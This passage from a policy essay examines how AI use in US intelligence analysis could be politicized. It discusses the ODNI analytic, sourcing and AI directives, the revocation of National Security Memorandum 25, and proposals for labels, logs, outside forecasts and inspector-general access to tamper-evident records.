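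In the Venezuelan case, the council noted that the country's security forces had fought the gang. This counts against the theory that the government directed the gang, but it fits the theory that the government saw the gang as a threat. A gang member's arrival in the United States is consistent with both theories. A program could repeat this comparison across thousands of reports and update the results whenever a new report arrived.

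People would still choose the explanations and the files, so a leader who controls those choices can distort the comparison too. Tompkins proposes publishing the evidence for and against every competing explanation, not just the one analysts prefer. He also suggests issuing narrow judgements separately, since officials are less likely to fight over whether a country bought certain tubes than over whether it is building a bomb. Readers could still pick the parts they like, as he admits, but the rest would be in the same document. The extra length seems worthwhile when a government is considering force.

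The CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with professional standards is less promising as a defence. Software can detect a missing source or a vague statement of probability. It may not detect that someone removed an explanation before the draft reached it, so the report could still score well for rigour. Tompkins warns that political influence on the process often leaves no visible sign in the final text.

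Software could also attach dissents to every copy and excerpt of an assessment, so that an official could not quote the main finding without them. But this would help only if people still dissented. The June memorandum orders the agencies to set up shared exchanges of AI models and data, which may save money and spread good tools. The exchanges could also lead several agencies to rely on the same model and make the same mistake. In 2002 the State and Energy departments dissented because their own specialists had looked at the evidence separately.

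An outside forecast would be harder for a leader to control. The forecasting website Metaculus compares how well AI programs and people predict future events. A congressional committee could quickly and cheaply get a second opinion from programs that have done well in such comparisons.

If the agencies say there is a 90 percent chance that a country will expel inspectors within six months, and the outside forecast is 30 percent, the committee has a reason to ask what evidence the agencies have. The difference alone does not show who is wrong, since the agencies may have secret evidence. A single outcome would not show this either, because an event with a 90 percent chance fails to happen one time in ten. But if the agencies gave ten separate events a 90 percent chance and only three happened, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation. If the events were independent and the forecasts were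 sound, the probability of three or fewer happening would be about one in 100,000.

This check works best for events that the public can observe by a set date. It is weaker for hidden facts, such as whether a country already has a secret weapon, because the answer may not emerge until after a war. A leader could also try several forecasting programs and cite the one with the most convenient forecast, so the committee should choose the programs and the wording of the questions before it sees any forecasts.

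### The rules on objectivity, sources and AI

Counsel Stack's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* reproduces a section of the 2004 intelligence reform law that requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for keeping finished reports objective and "independent of political considerations". The director can rewrite the agencies' internal directives, but only Congress can repeal this duty.

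Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, explain changes from earlier judgements and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. They must use agreed terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent. They must not combine a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse how likely an event is with how good the evidence is.

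An analyst who thinks her managers have broken these standards can complain to the ODNI ombuds. If she works outside ODNI, she normally has to use her agency's procedures first, unless she believes they would not keep her complaint confidential. The ombuds can open an inquiry and recommend a remedy, but the directive does not empower the ombuds to order one. Tompkins thinks ICD 203 is good at reducing unconscious bias but was never sufficient against deliberate political distortion.

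Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires each judgement that depends on a source to have a numbered note with enough detail for a cleared reader to find the original. In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without its notes and add them up to 30 days later, by which time a president may already have used force. Agencies must remove sourcing information from reports intended for the public.

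An agency must keep a record of sources that might disappear, such as a chat transcript, for at least one year. For assessments with a stated period of validity, including National Intelligence Estimates, it must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. Neither limit is long enough for a serious inquiry. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports 19 months after the Iraq estimate, and the Senate committee finished comparing the estimate with leaders' speeches more than five years after it was issued.

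A later standard, in effect since December 2024, added AI to the citation rules for the first time, according to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT ICD 206-01*. A sample citation in Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard* names the AI tool and quotes the analyst's prompt. Every agency should cite AI this way in all AI-assisted analysis, but the standard is about public and commercial information, so it may not cover a model that searches intercepted communications.

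ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines signed three days before the Biden administration ended, sets the broadest AI rules. Staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that uses AI and must be able to challenge and reject its output. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the information, for instance with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. They must also register their models and audit them periodically.

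These directives bind the intelligence agencies, but the false report about the Chinese ship originated in Special Operations Command, which is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. Pentagon rules may hold the command's analysts to similar standards, but as AI reaches three million staff, a growing share of AI output is likely to come from offices that ICD 505 does not cover.

### The revocation of National Security Memorandum 25

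Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office but left National Security Memorandum 25 in force for another 16 months. The memorandum, from October 2024, came with a framework of rules for AI in national security. One rule prohibited agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers that it was. Another prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.

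The June 2026 memorandum rescinded these rules "and associated guidance" without listing that guidance. ICD 505's own requirement to inform recipients may therefore still apply, but its section on managing risk depends on the revoked rules. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* describes a law that still requires the intelligence agencies to have AI policies covering testing and documentation for audits. The White House ordered a new governance policy by 3 September 2026 but did not require its publication. It also ordered a classified annex.

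In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the new memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it as a sign that the administration has become more careful about AI. Both readings have some support in the text, which orders testing, training and annual reviews but replaces specific prohibitions with general principles, at least in public.

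The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting free speech and privacy and avoiding ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It does not specify who is accountable for a false assessment. The Minab strike and the false ship report both happened while the old rules were in force, so the revocation cannot have caused them, but the old rules evidently did not prevent them either.

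### Secrecy around a model that nobody can fully explain

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that using advanced AI systems in secret makes it harder for legislators, courts and even officials inside the government to ensure that national security decisions are lawful, competent and properly explained. Governments hide much of their national security work from the public, and even people with access to an AI system may not understand why it produced a particular answer.

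Secrecy and unexplained model output are harder to deal with together because each removes a common remedy for the other. An inspector with a clearance can ask an analyst in a secret programme how she reached her conclusion, and thousands of outsiders can find and publish the faults of an unexplained model that is in public use. An inspector examining a secret model may have neither a reliable explanation nor outside users to find its faults.

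Human judgement is also hard to explain, and people can invent respectable reasons for a conclusion after the fact. In one way a model is easier to study, because an inspector can ask it the same question a hundred times, change one word and compare the answers. The inspector would need the exact version the agency used, with its instructions and sources. The June memorandum says suppliers must not be able to alter a model significantly without the government's approval. This would help an inspector only if agencies also kept the old versions.

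One of Deeks's proposals borrows from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve secret operations and notify Congress. A similar law could require approval and notice for especially risky uses of AI. Legislators would then know that a system existed before something went wrong, but they would still depend on the executive for most information about how it worked.

### Labels, responsible analysts and logs

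Labeling analysis that used AI is the easiest reform, and the agencies' rules already require it in many cases. But if the CIA succeeds in putting AI into all of its analysis software, the label will appear on everything and readers will soon ignore it. The label should therefore state what the AI did, because readers have much less reason to worry if it corrected the spelling than if it drafted the conclusion.

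Naming a responsible analyst would give inspectors someone to question. But it could also put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, especially if her manager chose the model and set the deadline. After the clearance revocations, many analysts would also fear having their names on an unwelcome finding. Agencies could leave the names out of the version leaders receive and keep them in a record available to an inspector general. That record should also name the person who asked for the assessment, anyone who changed the instructions, and the manager who approved the result.

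Logs would be the best way to expose a leader who kept asking an AI model until he got the answer he wanted, but they would have to include the discarded answers as well as the one in the report. The Cipher Brief proposes recording the requests and the reasons for choosing a model. An inspector would also need the model version, its standing instructions, the files it searched and every later edit. ICD 505 requires agencies to be able to trace inputs and outputs only "to the maximum extent practicable", which could let them delete the unwanted answers.

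Nobody could read every request that staff make to AI. If each of the Pentagon's three million staff made one request per working day, an illustrative rate, they would make about 750 million a year. A team that read 100,000 would see one in 7,500. Inspectors would do better to examine all the requests behind a few important assessments, such as any that a leader cites to justify force.

Logs could also make politicization worse. RSN's *Tinker Tailor Soldier MAGA* cites a Washington Post report that a team under Gabbard wanted access to the agencies' emails and chat logs. The Post's sources said the team hoped to search them with AI for efforts to undermine the administration's agenda. An analyst who asks a model for evidence against the president's view would leave a record that such a search might find, and she may not ask if she expects her superiors to read it.

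Foreign spies would also want the logs, which would show what the United States knows and is trying to learn. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified system used by the CIA and ODNI. A source said the breach did not affect classified systems. The risk is a reason to divide the logs and protect them well, though agencies already store secrets at least as sensitive.

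### Who could see the logs

Under current arrangements, the people who can most easily access a log are often those with the most reason to hide or misuse it.

| Who | How they could see a log | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agency managers | They run the systems and the audits | They may be responsible for the problem |
| Director of national intelligence | Authority over the agencies' AI rules | The president appoints and can dismiss the director |
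| ODNI ombuds | An inquiry into a complaint | Works within the director's office |
| Inspectors general | A legal right to agency records | Agency heads can block some inquiries |
| Congressional intelligence committees | A request or a subpoena | The majority may not ask, and the executive may refuse |
| Courts | An order during a lawsuit | The government can claim state secrecy |
| Journalists and the public | Information requests and leaks | Most logs would be classified |

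The current director, Jay Clayton, also took charge of the White House's AI policy in October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He is now responsible for both the agencies' AI safeguards and an administration policy that favours rapid adoption. A director with both jobs should not be the only person able to release a log.

Inspectors general are the most suitable readers because they have clearances, investigators and some legal independence. The CIA director can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the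 inspectors.

Congress could reduce this dependence by requiring agencies to send an inspector general a copy of the relevant log whenever an assessment supports a decision to use force. Managers would have no routine access to that copy, so they could not easily search it for disloyal analysts. The agency would also give the House and Senate intelligence committees a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but if the log later failed to match it, the committees would know that someone had changed the record, even if the inspector general who received the copy had been dismissed.
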